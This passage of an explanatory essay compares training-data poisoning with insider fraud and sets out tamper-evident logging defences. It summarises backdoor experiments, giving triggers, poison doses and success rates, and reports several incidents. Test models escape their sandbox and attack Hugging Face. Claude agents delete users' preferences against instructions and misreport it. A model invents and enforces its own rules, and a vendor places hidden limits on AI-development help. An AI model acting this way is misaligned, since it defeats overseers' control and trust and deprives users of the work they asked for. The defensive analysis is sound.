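An engineer can meet this requirement for a simple field. A program that imports people's ages can reject anything except whole numbers from 0 to 120, and a reviewer can verify that it always does. For web text, it isn't clear what "valid" should mean. If it means readable text in the right language that doesn't duplicate another page, the planted documents pass and case B breaks no rule. If it means text that won't teach a model harmful behaviour, no one can certify the import procedure, because no general test for poison is known. A trigger can be almost any phrase, and a page that uses a rare phrase may look ordinary.

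The other rules don't help keep the documents out. Certified programs import them, staff approve the crawl, and the log is complete. Biba had made this limit explicit by defining integrity as keeping to a standard, whether or not the standard is any good. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee instead defines it by its result, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system's behaviour. By that definition, the finished model in case B lacks integrity, even though everyone who built it followed the procedures.

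A developer could at least treat some sources with more suspicion than others. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), which applies older security principles to machine learning, notes that training data often come from several sources with different guarantees of integrity. The developer could require independent confirmation of anything from a weak source. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) does this for the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks, and names both Biba's and Clark and Wilson's models as ancestors of its method. An untrusted note gains authority only if it is supported by at least two independent parties that use separate authenticated channels or belong to separately administered organisations. An outsider with 250 websites couldn't meet that condition just by repeating a claim on all of them. But most legitimate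 web pages couldn't meet it either, so applying it to a whole crawl would mean discarding most of the data.

Even where C5 fails to keep poisoned data out, an investigator who later finds one planted document can use the log to find out when the crawler fetched it, from which address, and which scripts processed it.

### Recent uses in machine learning

Much of the recent work that draws on these models protects what AI agents read and remember, rather than training data. *ClawMMU* (2026) applies Biba's low-water mark to agent memory. A note derived from several others gets the lowest authority among them, and only the owner can raise it. The paper points out two complications that older systems didn't face. An untrusted language model writes the derived notes, and restoring a saved state can bring back old notes. Training datasets have the second problem too, because restoring a backup may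 bring back records that somebody had since marked as untrusted.

*ContextNest* (2026) applies separation of duties to documents that agents consult. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote themselves, whatever their rank. The system enforces this rule when a document's status changes, so a user can't evade it with a modified program on their own computer. In the ungoverned mode, one author can write and publish in a single step. An investigator would therefore need to know which mode was in use in month 1.

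*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) deals with training pipelines directly. It describes a prototype, tested on two example pipelines, that collects verifiable records of where datasets and models came from and how they are connected, and protects them with trusted hardware and transparency logs. In case A, such records could help an investigator show that the training program read a different dataset from the one reviewers approved. In case B, they would correctly show that the program read the approved dataset, which included the planted documents.

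### Are the rules too rigid?

Engineers clean and relabel training data constantly, often with temporary scripts. Certifying each script and involving a second person in each correction could slow them enough that they work around the rules. The workshop's assurance group had a similar worry about systems whose structure changes quickly.

Clark and Wilson restrict how data change but not how often, so a relabelling tool can be a certified procedure and make thousands of corrections a day. The participants also saw that valid data can become invalid for many reasons, and concluded that a system may need special procedures to repair such data.

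For one-off scripts, a developer can let engineers edit a working copy freely and apply the rules only when somebody moves the result into the approved dataset, much as *ContextNest* separates drafts from published documents. A reviewer can then sample only the changes instead of the whole dataset. If the insider hides the 400 swaps among 50,000 legitimate label changes, the reviewer needs to check about 375 labels instead of about 7,850 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one swap. The reviewer still has to recognise a wrong label, which is easy for a death threat but hard for a sarcastic remark.

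Auditors can also verify data that keep changing. According to Katzke and Ruthberg, auditors of busy systems can take a snapshot, balance everything they can, and list unfinished transactions as "suspense items" to settle at the next snapshot. In a labelling project, this list would include messages that one annotator has relabelled and a second hasn't yet confirmed. Most should be settled within a month, and an auditor can ask about the rest.

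A harder problem is that steps certified individually may not be valid in combination. The assurance group asked whether a group of well-formed transactions is itself well-formed, and doubted that Clark and Wilson's induction argument held for anything beyond "toy systems". Training pipelines can have this problem. Suppose a reviewer certifies a filter on the condition that it removes no more than 5% of the messages from any group of speakers. Three such filters in a row can remove over 14% of one group's messages, although each meets its condition. Somebody therefore has to certify each filter and also verify the dataset after the last one.

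## Append-only logs and what they can prove

Clark and Wilson wanted a log entry for every change, but an insider who can edit the log can later remove entries. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach accepted that nobody can practically stop a log's operator from altering or destroying it, so they aimed to make every alteration detectable. Detection requires someone outside the operator's control to hold a short summary (32 bytes is enough) of the log from before the alteration.

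### Chaining each entry to the one before

The simplest log of this kind is a hash chain. The logging program stores each entry together with a hash that covers both the entry and the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

Changing entry 500 changes hash 500, which changes hash 501, and so on to the end of the log, so the last hash, or head, depends on every entry. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed this kind of linking in 1991 for dating documents, so that a timestamping service couldn't later insert a backdated document among the old ones.

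*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes and tests a small Python library that applies this approach to data work. The library adds an entry to a hash chain for each step of a workflow, such as a change to a table, a model's output or a reviewer's approval. Each entry also lists the earlier entries it depends on, so an auditor can start from a conclusion and retrieve every entry that led to it. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an ordinary list, and verifying a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. In 2,000 trials, a program edited, moved, deleted or inserted an event, and verification detected the change every time.

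As Nakrani points out, a working hash chain has to get this perfect score. But the trials cover only an attacker who changes an event and leaves the other hashes alone. The insider in case A could change 400 entries and recompute every later hash with the same library. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 1,048,576 entries would take less than a minute, and the new chain would pass verification. Only a copy of the old head, kept where the insider couldn't reach it, would expose the change. Nakrani acknowledges this gap and leaves publishing the head to future work.

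A hash chain is also an inefficient way to prove that a single record belongs to the log, because the operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. For a randomly chosen record in case A, those hashes average about 17 megabytes. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log with 80 million events, the proof takes 800 megabytes, compared with 3 kilobytes in their own design.

### A tree of eight records

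Crosby and Wallach started from the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of one after another. The method is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose a dataset has eight messages and each message's hash is a two-digit number. To combine a left hash a with a right hash b, the program calculates 3a + 7b and keeps the last two digits. (A real tree uses a hash such as SHA-256. This toy rule would be very easy to cheat.)

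| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Records 1 to 8 | 14, 53, 37, 80, 62, 25, 93, 48 |
| Pairs | 13, 71, 61, 15 |
| Groups of four | 36, 88 |
| Root | 24 |

For example, the first pair gives 3 × 14 + 7 × 53 = 413, which leaves 13. The single hash at the top, called the root, depends on all eight records.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. Suppose an auditor has record 6 and a trustworthy copy of the root. The operator sends three hashes: 62 for record 5, 15 for records 7 and 8, and 36 for records 1 to 4. The auditor hashes record 6 to get 25, and then combines:

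- 62 and 25 give 61
- 61 and 15 give 88
- 36 and 88 give 24, which matches the root

If someone had changed the label of record 6 so that its hash became 26, the same steps would end at 71. The auditor never needs to see the other seven messages.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose the auditor also kept the root from when the log had only six records. The program got that root, 35, by combining 36, for records 1 to 4, directly with 61, for records 5 and 6. The operator now sends 36, 61 and 15. The auditor combines 36 and 61 and gets the old root, 35. The auditor then combines 61 and 15 to get 88, and 36 and 88 to get the new root, 24. Since both roots can be computed using the same 36 and 61, the first six records must be the same in both versions.

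Suppose instead that somebody had changed record 2 in the meantime, so that its hash rose from 53 to 54. The hash of the first four records would be 57 and the new root 87. If the operator sends 57, the auditor gets 98 for the old root instead of 35. If the operator sends 36, the old root comes out right but the new one doesn't. With the toy rule, a dishonest operator could eventually find other numbers that fit both roots, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256.

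Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. The dataset in case A has 2 to the power 20 records, so a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. In Crosby and Wallach's test, one processor core added 1,750 events per second to the log. At that rate, logging all the records in case A would take about ten minutes.

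### Finding 400 labels in two trees

A developer who kept the tree from before month 1, including its intermediate hashes, can also use it to find the altered records. The auditor builds a second tree from the present dataset and compares the two roots. If they differ, the auditor compares the two hashes below each root with their counterparts in the other tree and follows only the branches where they differ. Finding one changed label takes at most 41 comparisons, and finding the 400 swapped labels, scattered at random, takes about 9,200.

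An auditor with both trees on one computer could simply compare the two lists of record hashes. The search is more useful when another organisation holds the old tree, because that organisation would have to send only about 300 kilobytes of hashes instead of 34 megabytes. The records must keep their positions, however, because inserting a message near the beginning would move every later record along by one and change almost every hash.

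The full tree takes about 67 megabytes. An auditor who kept only the root could show that something had changed but not where. The full tree can also help restore the labels in case A when every backup is gone. It contains no labels, but each message can only be labelled "harmful" or "harmless", so the auditor can switch a suspicious label back, hash the record again and see whether the result matches the old hash.

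Honest corrections also show up as differences in this comparison. An append-only log keeps the old entry and adds each correction as a new one, so the auditor only has to investigate differences without a logged correction.

### An operator with two histories

These proofs depend on the auditor having the right root. The log's operator supplies the roots, and the insider in case A might be the operator or control the operator's computer. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the operator can't be trusted at all. Older designs protected only the entries made before an honest operator turned dishonest or an intruder took over.

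A dishonest operator can keep two logs instead of rewriting one. In case A, it might show the auditor a log with the original labels and the training team a log with the 400 swaps. Each log has valid inclusion proofs and grows consistently from one day to the next, so the auditor and the training team could run every check described so far and find nothing wrong.

If the operator shows people different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing roots. The operator has to sign each root with a secret key so that anyone can verify where it came from. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries are proof of misconduct that the operator can't easily explain away. Outside witnesses can make this comparison by storing the signed roots they receive, asking for a consistency proof between each root and the next, and exchanging roots with other witnesses. They don't need to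 see the data, so a company could ask a competitor or a university to be a witness.

Crosby and Wallach divide the checks between two groups. Whoever submits an entry should request an inclusion proof and immediately pass the signed root to the auditors. The auditors, who serve as witnesses, check that the roots are consistent and that older entries are still present. Every root must be checked by at least one auditor, and at least one auditor must be honest. If the operator knows that nobody will check a new entry, it can alter that entry without being caught.

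In case A, the company that supplied the labels would request proofs for each batch it delivers. A witness would collect a root and a consistency proof every day, which together take less than a kilobyte. Before each training run, the training team should also compute the root of the files it is about to use and compare it with the one the witness holds, a step that is easy to overlook. Otherwise the training program can read a different copy of the data even though the log is sound.

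The interval between checks limits what the log can prove. If a witness collects roots on the first of each month, an insider can add an entry on the 3rd and rewrite it on the 20th without contradicting any root the witness holds.

### From website certificates to models and datasets

Browsers were the first to depend on such public logs on a large scale. A browser confirms that it has reached the right website by checking the site's certificate, which is issued by a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites' identities. In 2011 somebody broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar. That attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs of the certificates that authorities issue, according to *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025). A logged certificate may still be false, but the log lets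 the website's real owner find it and hold the authority that issued it to account.

Public logs help owners catch false entries only if the owners check them. A bank that never searches certificate logs for its own name won't notice a false certificate, however well the logs work. Likewise, a public log of dataset changes wouldn't help dataset owners detect tampering if none of them read it.

Sigstore applies the method to open-source software. A developer proves control of an online account, receives a certificate for a short-lived key, and signs the software with that key. A public log, Rekor, then stores the details of the signature. Short-lived keys help because developers are bad at looking after permanent ones. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, has offered signatures with permanent keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite findings that fewer than 2% of its models use them.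 The main public collection of Python packages dropped a similar option after few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore to machine-learning models and released the result as an open-source library. A user who downloads a signed model can verify that it is the same version everybody else gets. The publisher has to watch the log for signatures it didn't make, which could come from a stolen account. Researchers had already found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that model hubs can introduce signing without waiting for every training tool to support it. This is their reply to developers who would object that the tools still change too quickly and that the protection costs too much.

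They also propose that developers publish a commitment to their training data, such as a Merkle root, so that they can later prove whether it included a particular record. If the records are sorted by hash, a developer can prove that one is absent by showing that the hashes that would come just before and after it are next to each other in the list. In case B, a developer who learned of one planted document could prove to customers whether its dataset contained that document. But the proof would cover only the exact text. If the outsider had placed a slightly different version on each of the 250 websites, changing only a comma, the developer could prove that the known version was absent even if the other 249 were in the dataset.

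A commitment to a dataset doesn't prove that the developer trained on it. Researchers have designed proofs of training, but some require the developer to give the verifier the complete dataset, and those that keep it secret require too much computation for large models.

Atlas, a prototype by Spoczynski and colleagues, runs the training program inside a protected area of the processor, which isolates it from the rest of the machine and can confirm which software is running. Atlas hashes the inputs and outputs of each step. It signs a record of these hashes in the format of C2PA, a standard first used to document the origin of photographs and videos, and stores it in an extended version of Rekor. Each record contains the hash of the previous step's record, so an auditor can trace a finished model back to its dataset.

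Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT. Storing the results of earlier checks cut verification time by up to half. The results are encouraging, but the tests covered only two small pipelines. Most training of large models runs on graphics processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues note that support for confirming what runs on them is still incomplete. They also assume that the log's operator is honest, so a developer who can't assume this would need to add outside witnesses.

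In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and their partners advised formally certifying datasets, which a data provider can do by signing a dataset's root hash. Recording that certificate in a public log makes it harder to replace quietly. A customer who gets the data and the hashes from the same server has much less protection, because an intruder on that server can change both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

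In July 2026 Hugging Face had to answer, at short notice, whether someone had altered any of the datasets it hosts. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and the models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. The models were apparently looking for answers to the test rather than trying to change data, but they obtained write permissions, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face therefore couldn't rule out changes based only on the models' apparent goal.

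Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications the company hosts for users. It also says the company verified its own published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) and found them clean. It does not explain how the company checked the datasets.

A technical report followed on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the packages and container images matched their expected hashes, a source code review found no unauthorised changes, and the models had read an internal database but never written to it. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) relays the findings that the models accessed five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test, and that no other customer-facing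 datasets or models were affected. noze's summary doesn't mention a comparison of hosted datasets with earlier hashes.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the company's software than for its customers' datasets. A package that still matches a hash from before 9 July hasn't changed, provided the intruder couldn't edit the list of hashes. "No evidence of tampering" is weaker, because it depends on where the company looked and what its records could have shown. Dubach similarly points out that Hugging Face ruled out writes to the database only from the machines it examined. None of this suggests that anyone altered a dataset. The company investigated within days and had records of over 17,000 of the models' actions. An investigator starting nine months later would probably have much less evidence.

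Users could do part of the check themselves. Hugging Face keeps datasets in Git, a version-control system that computes each saved version's identifier from its files and the version before it, so a Git history is a hash chain. A developer who had recorded the identifier of a dataset version before 9 July could fetch the dataset again and see whether that version still existed and whether later ones built on it. Developers who always download the latest version without recording its identifier can't make this comparison.

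With a public log and witnesses, Hugging Face could have done this for every dataset at once by comparing its signed roots from before and after the attack. It would then have had to separate the intruder's changes from publishers' ordinary updates during the same days. Signatures would help, but if datasets are signed as rarely as models, most of the honest updates would also be unsigned. An intruder with a publisher's stolen password could also have added a properly logged change, which only that publisher would be likely to recognise as false.

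### Records that were false on arrival

A log can prove that a record hasn't changed since someone entered it, but not that the record was sound when it was entered. Crosby and Wallach state that a malicious user can insert garbage, and Nakrani assumes that whoever records an event does so honestly. In case B, all 250 planted documents would have valid inclusion proofs. Those proofs could later stop the developer from denying that the documents were in the dataset, but they wouldn't help anyone recognise the documents as harmful.

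In case C, the result depends on when the logging starts. If the test program logs each of the 600 results as soon as the run ends, and a witness holds the roots, the 12 overwritten results will contradict the log. If the developer logs only the finished report, the log will protect the false 1% failure rate just as well as it would a true one. A developer could also run the test several times and log only the best attempt. One remedy is to log the planned number of runs before the test begins, so that a missing run shows.

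The same remedy works for datasets. The sooner a record enters the log, the less time anyone has to change it unseen. In case A, annotators could sign each label when they submit it, before it reaches the developer's storage. An auditor could then check every label against its annotator's signature, and to change a label undetected, the insider would need the annotator's key as well as write access to the dataset. Signing would not prevent a dishonest annotator from submitting a wrong label.

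### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

Privacy laws can require a company to delete personal data, which seems impossible if the data is in a log that nobody can change. For example, a person whose name and medical history appear in one of the messages in case A might ask the developer to erase that message. If the log contains the message itself, removing it breaks the chain of hashes.

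The usual solution is to keep the message outside the log and enter only its hash. AuditWeave allows this and recommends it for confidential documents. The developer can then delete the message and leave the hash in place, and every other proof still works. But a hash doesn't always hide what it was made from. If a record contains only a ten-digit telephone number, anyone can hash all ten billion possibilities and find the match, probably within minutes.

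A developer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. The developer stores the salt with the record and deletes both together. Without the salt, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash. Encrypting each record with its own key and then destroying the key has a similar effect, and it also makes copies in hard-to-reach old backups unreadable. Whether the remaining hash still counts as personal data is a legal question, and the answer may vary by country.

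Many deletions follow a schedule, and Crosby and Wallach have a method for verifying them. Each entry carries a tag, and each hash higher up in the tree also covers a summary of the tags below it. Suppose the tag is the date until which the company must keep the entry, and the summary is the latest such date in the branch. Once that date has passed, the operator can delete the branch's entries and keep only its hash and summary. An auditor can then verify that the operator deleted nothing too early.

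An insider could misuse any of these methods to destroy evidence. Once the 400 messages in case A and their salts are gone, nobody can establish which labels the messages had. The developer should log each deletion as a new entry that gives the record's number, the reason, who requested it and who approved it. An auditor in month 10 couldn't read the deleted messages, but could see that 400 deletion requests were logged in the same week and investigate them.

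## How data poisoning differs from insider fraud

Bookkeepers compare records and divide duties largely because some employees steal. Both methods help against the insider in case A, who changes existing records, but do little against the outsider in case B. Insider fraud is the older problem, and investigators have decades of figures on how long it lasts and how it is discovered.

### What fraud examiners have found

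The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. It published its first study of investigators' cases in 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Investigators caught a third within six months, but 5% continued for more than five years. The nine-month lag in the three invented cases is ordinary by these standards.

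Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and customers and vendors about a third. Account reconciliation exposed only 5%, but the frauds it caught had lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 12 for those exposed by a tip. Regular reconciliation may catch fraud sooner, or the frauds it catches may be cruder. Fraudsters had also forced or altered a reconciliation in 7% of cases.

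The ACFE also found at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of fraudsters: 39% lived beyond their means, 29% had financial difficulties, 17% were unusually close to a vendor or customer, and 12% were unwilling to share their duties. Refusing to take vacations was among the signs associated with the longest frauds, presumably because a stand-in would see the records.

These figures come from a survey in which each examiner described the largest fraud they had recently investigated. ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who was responsible. Frauds that nobody noticed are missing, which probably makes the typical lag look too short. The focus on large cases has the opposite effect, because frauds that last longer tend to cost more.

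Case C resembles financial statement fraud, in which somebody misstates figures that other people rely on. This was the rarest type in the survey, at 6% of cases, and lasted a median of 24 months. Of those responsible, 16% were under excessive pressure to perform, compared with 5% across all cases. A developer who overwrites 12 failed safety runs shortly before a release date would fit that description well.

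### How poisoning became a separate threat

An outsider can corrupt a model without access to its data. For example, if a spam filter learns from messages that users mark as junk, a spammer can send junk full of words from ordinary invoices until the filter starts blocking real invoices. An auditor who checked the training data would find nothing false in it, since the messages really were junk and the users labelled them correctly.

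A backdoor is harder to notice than a filter that blocks invoices. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could plant one in an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. They trained language models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. The training data for each model was 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. If the backdoor survived, the trigger would make an agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it.

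The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on that company's own computers without further action by the attacker. They also wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others stated this rule in ordinary prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine fix, and these worked better in most set-ups.

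With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. The punctuation trigger was much weaker, reaching 10.5% with the largest agent. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Their scores on general tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After the first stage of training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

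Counting 32 attempts makes the attack look more reliable than it would be for a user who meets the trigger only once, though an agent in daily use might meet it many times. The attack worked better on larger models in every set-up, but all three models are small by commercial standards, so the experiment can't show whether this trend continues at commercial sizes.

The experiment also used far more poison than case B. At 0.1%, the poison amounts to 100 million tokens, or about 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The largest model still issued the command in some tests when the poison was 0.0005% of the data, or about 500 documents, but the researchers trained only one model at each lower dose. Case B relies on Anand's figure of fewer than 300 files, which is somewhat below the experiment's smallest dose.

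The harm from poisoned documents depends on which documents are poisoned as well as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a fixed number of poisoned examples. They kept the clean data, the trigger and the target behaviour the same and changed only which examples they poisoned. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Some examples duplicate each other's effect, while others have more effect together than separately. The range could differ for poison introduced during a model's initial training on web text, but an investigator who finds 250 planted documents can't calculate the harm from their number alone.

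### Finding 250 documents by reading

Suppose the training set in case B contains 100 million documents. Under the sampling rule used for case A, a reviewer would have to read about 1.2 million of them to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250. That is about 150 times the sample needed in case A. Reading them at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

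The reviewer must also recognise the planted document, which is hard because a programmer's note that mentions a file path and a download command looks like thousands of genuine notes. A reviewer who recognised one planted document in ten would need to read about 12 million documents to find one. Searching for the trigger phrase would be far quicker, but someone would have to know the phrase first.

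### The two threats side by side

| | Insider fraud | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Personal gain, usually money | A change in how a model behaves |
| Authority needed | A job with access to the employer's assets or records | None, if the developer collects data from the open web |
| Number of records | Usually grows while the fraud continues | A few hundred may be enough |
| Counterpart record | Often exists at a bank, customer or supplier | Exists only if somebody altered an earlier record |
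| Must totals balance? | Yes, or the gap may expose the theft | No |
| When the harm appears | From the first theft | After training, and with a backdoor only when the trigger appears |
| Who notices | Mostly colleagues, customers and vendors | Users who meet the trigger, if anyone |
| Does correcting the record undo the harm? | It repairs the books but doesn't return the money | No, the trained model stays as it is |

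Fraud investigators can often trace the money, since an employee who steals may buy a car that their salary wouldn't cover. A data poisoner may instead want a competitor's product to fail or a model to recommend a particular company, and neither aim would show in the poisoner's spending. Someone could still pay an insider to poison the data, so financial signs are weak but not worthless evidence in a poisoning case.

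By definition, every fraudster in ACFE's survey worked for the organisation they defrauded. An investigator could therefore start with a list of employees and what each could access, but in case B the attacker isn't on that list.

Evidence builds up as the number of false records grows. A fraudster who wants more money has to keep stealing, and the median fraud in the survey cost its victim about $9,400 for each month it continued. Each month adds false invoices or altered files that someone might notice. The outsider in case B can publish 250 documents in a week and never touch them again, so the ninth month adds no new evidence.

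In case A, investigators can check the swapped labels against the annotators' submissions, much as they would check a false payment against a bank statement. In case B, they have no separate record that contradicts the planted documents. In this respect, case A is closer to fraud than to case B.

Double-entry bookkeeping also requires every amount to appear twice, once where the money came from and once where it went. An employee who takes $500 has to invent a $500 expense or leave the accounts unbalanced. This partly explains why concealment is so common. Of the fraudsters, 39% created false paper documents, 28% altered electronic files, and only 11% concealed nothing. Datasets have no such rule. The insider in case A balanced the swaps only in case someone compared the counts, and the outsider in case B adds 250 pages to a total that changes with every crawl.

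Insider fraud causes a loss as soon as the money is stolen, but a backdoor may stay inactive long after training, until the attacker decides to use it. Waiting for a visible loss is therefore an even worse way to detect a backdoor than to detect fraud.

This delay also affects who can report the problem. Most tips about fraud come from people close to it, such as a colleague who sees an odd invoice or a supplier who was never paid. The outsider in case B has no colleagues at the developer who could report them. Users can report strange behaviour, as they did before OpenAI traced the goblins, but a user whose input contains a trigger may see only one strange answer and forget about it. Keeping the exact input with each complaint would at least let an investigator look for a phrase that several complaints share.

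After a fraud, a company can correct its accounts and rely on them for its next decision, even if it never gets the money back. Of the organisations in ACFE's survey, 56% recovered nothing and 15% recovered everything. Deleting 250 poisoned documents from a dataset, by contrast, fixes only future training runs. A model that has already learned a backdoor from them keeps it until the developer retrains, repairs or withdraws the model.

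### Insiders who poison

The insider in case A belongs in both columns. They misuse their position as a fraudster does, and a comparison with older records exposes the change. But they want to change a model, and restoring the 400 labels doesn't repair a model that has already learned the wrong ones. Under ACFE's definition, this isn't occupational fraud unless the insider profits from it.

A cleverer insider would plant new records instead of altering existing ones. An engineer responsible for choosing data sources could add 250 websites to the crawl list, each with one harmful document. The existing labels would still match an earlier copy of the data, and the log would show an approved addition. An investigator would have to find out who proposed each source and why, which is much easier if the developer recorded the reason at the time.

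Insiders also know things that outsiders have to guess. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker didn't know the format of the finished agent's instructions. An insider could look it up and write poison to match. An insider may also be able to test the attack in advance. Muhamed and colleagues built a program that learns from a few hundred trial runs which sets of poisoned examples work best. It raised the attack's success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the strongest earlier selection methods they compared. Hundreds of small training runs on an employer's computers would leave records of who started them and on which data. But the program also worked when it learned from small runs and chose poison for larger ones, so an insider could do much of the testing elsewhere.

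Separation of duties makes such attacks harder but fails if colleagues collude, which is common in fraud cases. Of the 2,054 cases for which ACFE reports losses by number of perpetrators, about half involved two or more people.

### AI systems as insiders

A language model that cleans data or writes training examples has some of the same opportunities as a dishonest engineer. In principle, it could plant examples that give its successor a behaviour the developer didn't choose. The goblin habit at OpenAI accidentally spread in a similar way.

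Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published assessments of the broader risk that a model might work against its developer or users. Its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with what people intended the model to do. The report included reviews by an internal team and by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Publishing an outside review alongside the company's own conclusions follows much the same principle as an external audit.

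According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested on its similarity, in training and behaviour, to earlier models that many people had used without signs of intentional misbehaviour. This is reasonable evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but weaker evidence against poisoned training data, because a backdoor wouldn't show in ordinary use. If an earlier model had planted the backdoor, the similarity might even be partly a result of it.

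### The accusations against Claude in November 2026

In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of quietly damaging their machine-learning projects. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), the dispute began on 24 November, when the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage research "at every stage". The post got nearly 3 million views.

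Developers had some reason for suspicion. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models without telling users. A Russian-language article, *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), reports that the limits covered work such as building training pipelines and designing specialised chips. Anthropic estimated that the practice affected about 0.03% of traffic and dropped it on 10 June, after two days. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert called the hidden loss of access "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage".

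On 27 November a developer known as Astropulse posted pictures from two image models trained on his own pixel art. The one he had built with Claude still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini Neon produced clean images after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and given the model too few high-resolution examples, although all the tests passed. The comparison covers only one project on each side, and a coding mistake or different training settings could also explain the difference.

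Keeper, an AI matchmaking company, published more detailed evidence. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) relays a timeline from Keeper's founder, Jake Kozloski. An engineer had compiled it from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code history, and Neon had summarised it:

- On 15 October an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members had entered, including skin tone.
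- On 20 October Keeper's machine-learning lead told it to keep each preference unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about an hour and a half, Claude's helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and excluded both ethnicity and skin tone by default.
- On 22 October Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later, one of its agents recommended that a human decide, but another deleted the preferences anyway, and Claude reported the change as part of a fix.
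- On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included.

Keeper calculates that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all those preferences. A member who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost both preferences. If the exhibits are genuine, they are strong evidence that Claude's agents made a change that contradicted their instructions and that Claude misdescribed it in messages to staff. Keeper also had a counterpart record from the start, the preferences its members entered, which it could have compared with those the model used.

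Anthropic denies that it trained Claude to sabotage work. Its spokesman Edwin Arbus called the hidden limits in June a mistake and attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes up a rule during a long task and then follows it too strictly. He said this also happened in Anthropic's own work and in models without the latest training changes, including Opus 5.5, which is listed as co-author of Keeper's disputed code. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic did restrict some of Fable 5.2's research abilities that could greatly speed up AI development. Arbus said this limits what the model can do and doesn't make it undermine users' work.

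The logs aren't enough to settle this disagreement. They show a rule about protected traits that could have come from deliberate training, excessive caution or a misunderstanding that one agent passed to the next. The rule also discarded preferences about features that Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles, so at least part of the damage looks like careless programming. A dating service also isn't an obvious competitor to Anthropic, so Keeper's case is poor evidence that Claude sabotages rival AI research. Intent remains possible in the other cases, but nobody has proved it in any of them.

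The way Keeper searched for an explanation adds to the uncertainty. Kozloski said he asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. Asking Claude is no better, if Drew Breunig is right. Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, is cited by RBC-Ukraine as arguing that a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its original decision was right. A fairer audit would ask the auditor to list every difference between the instructions and the code, in work by several models and by people, without saying who wrote which part.

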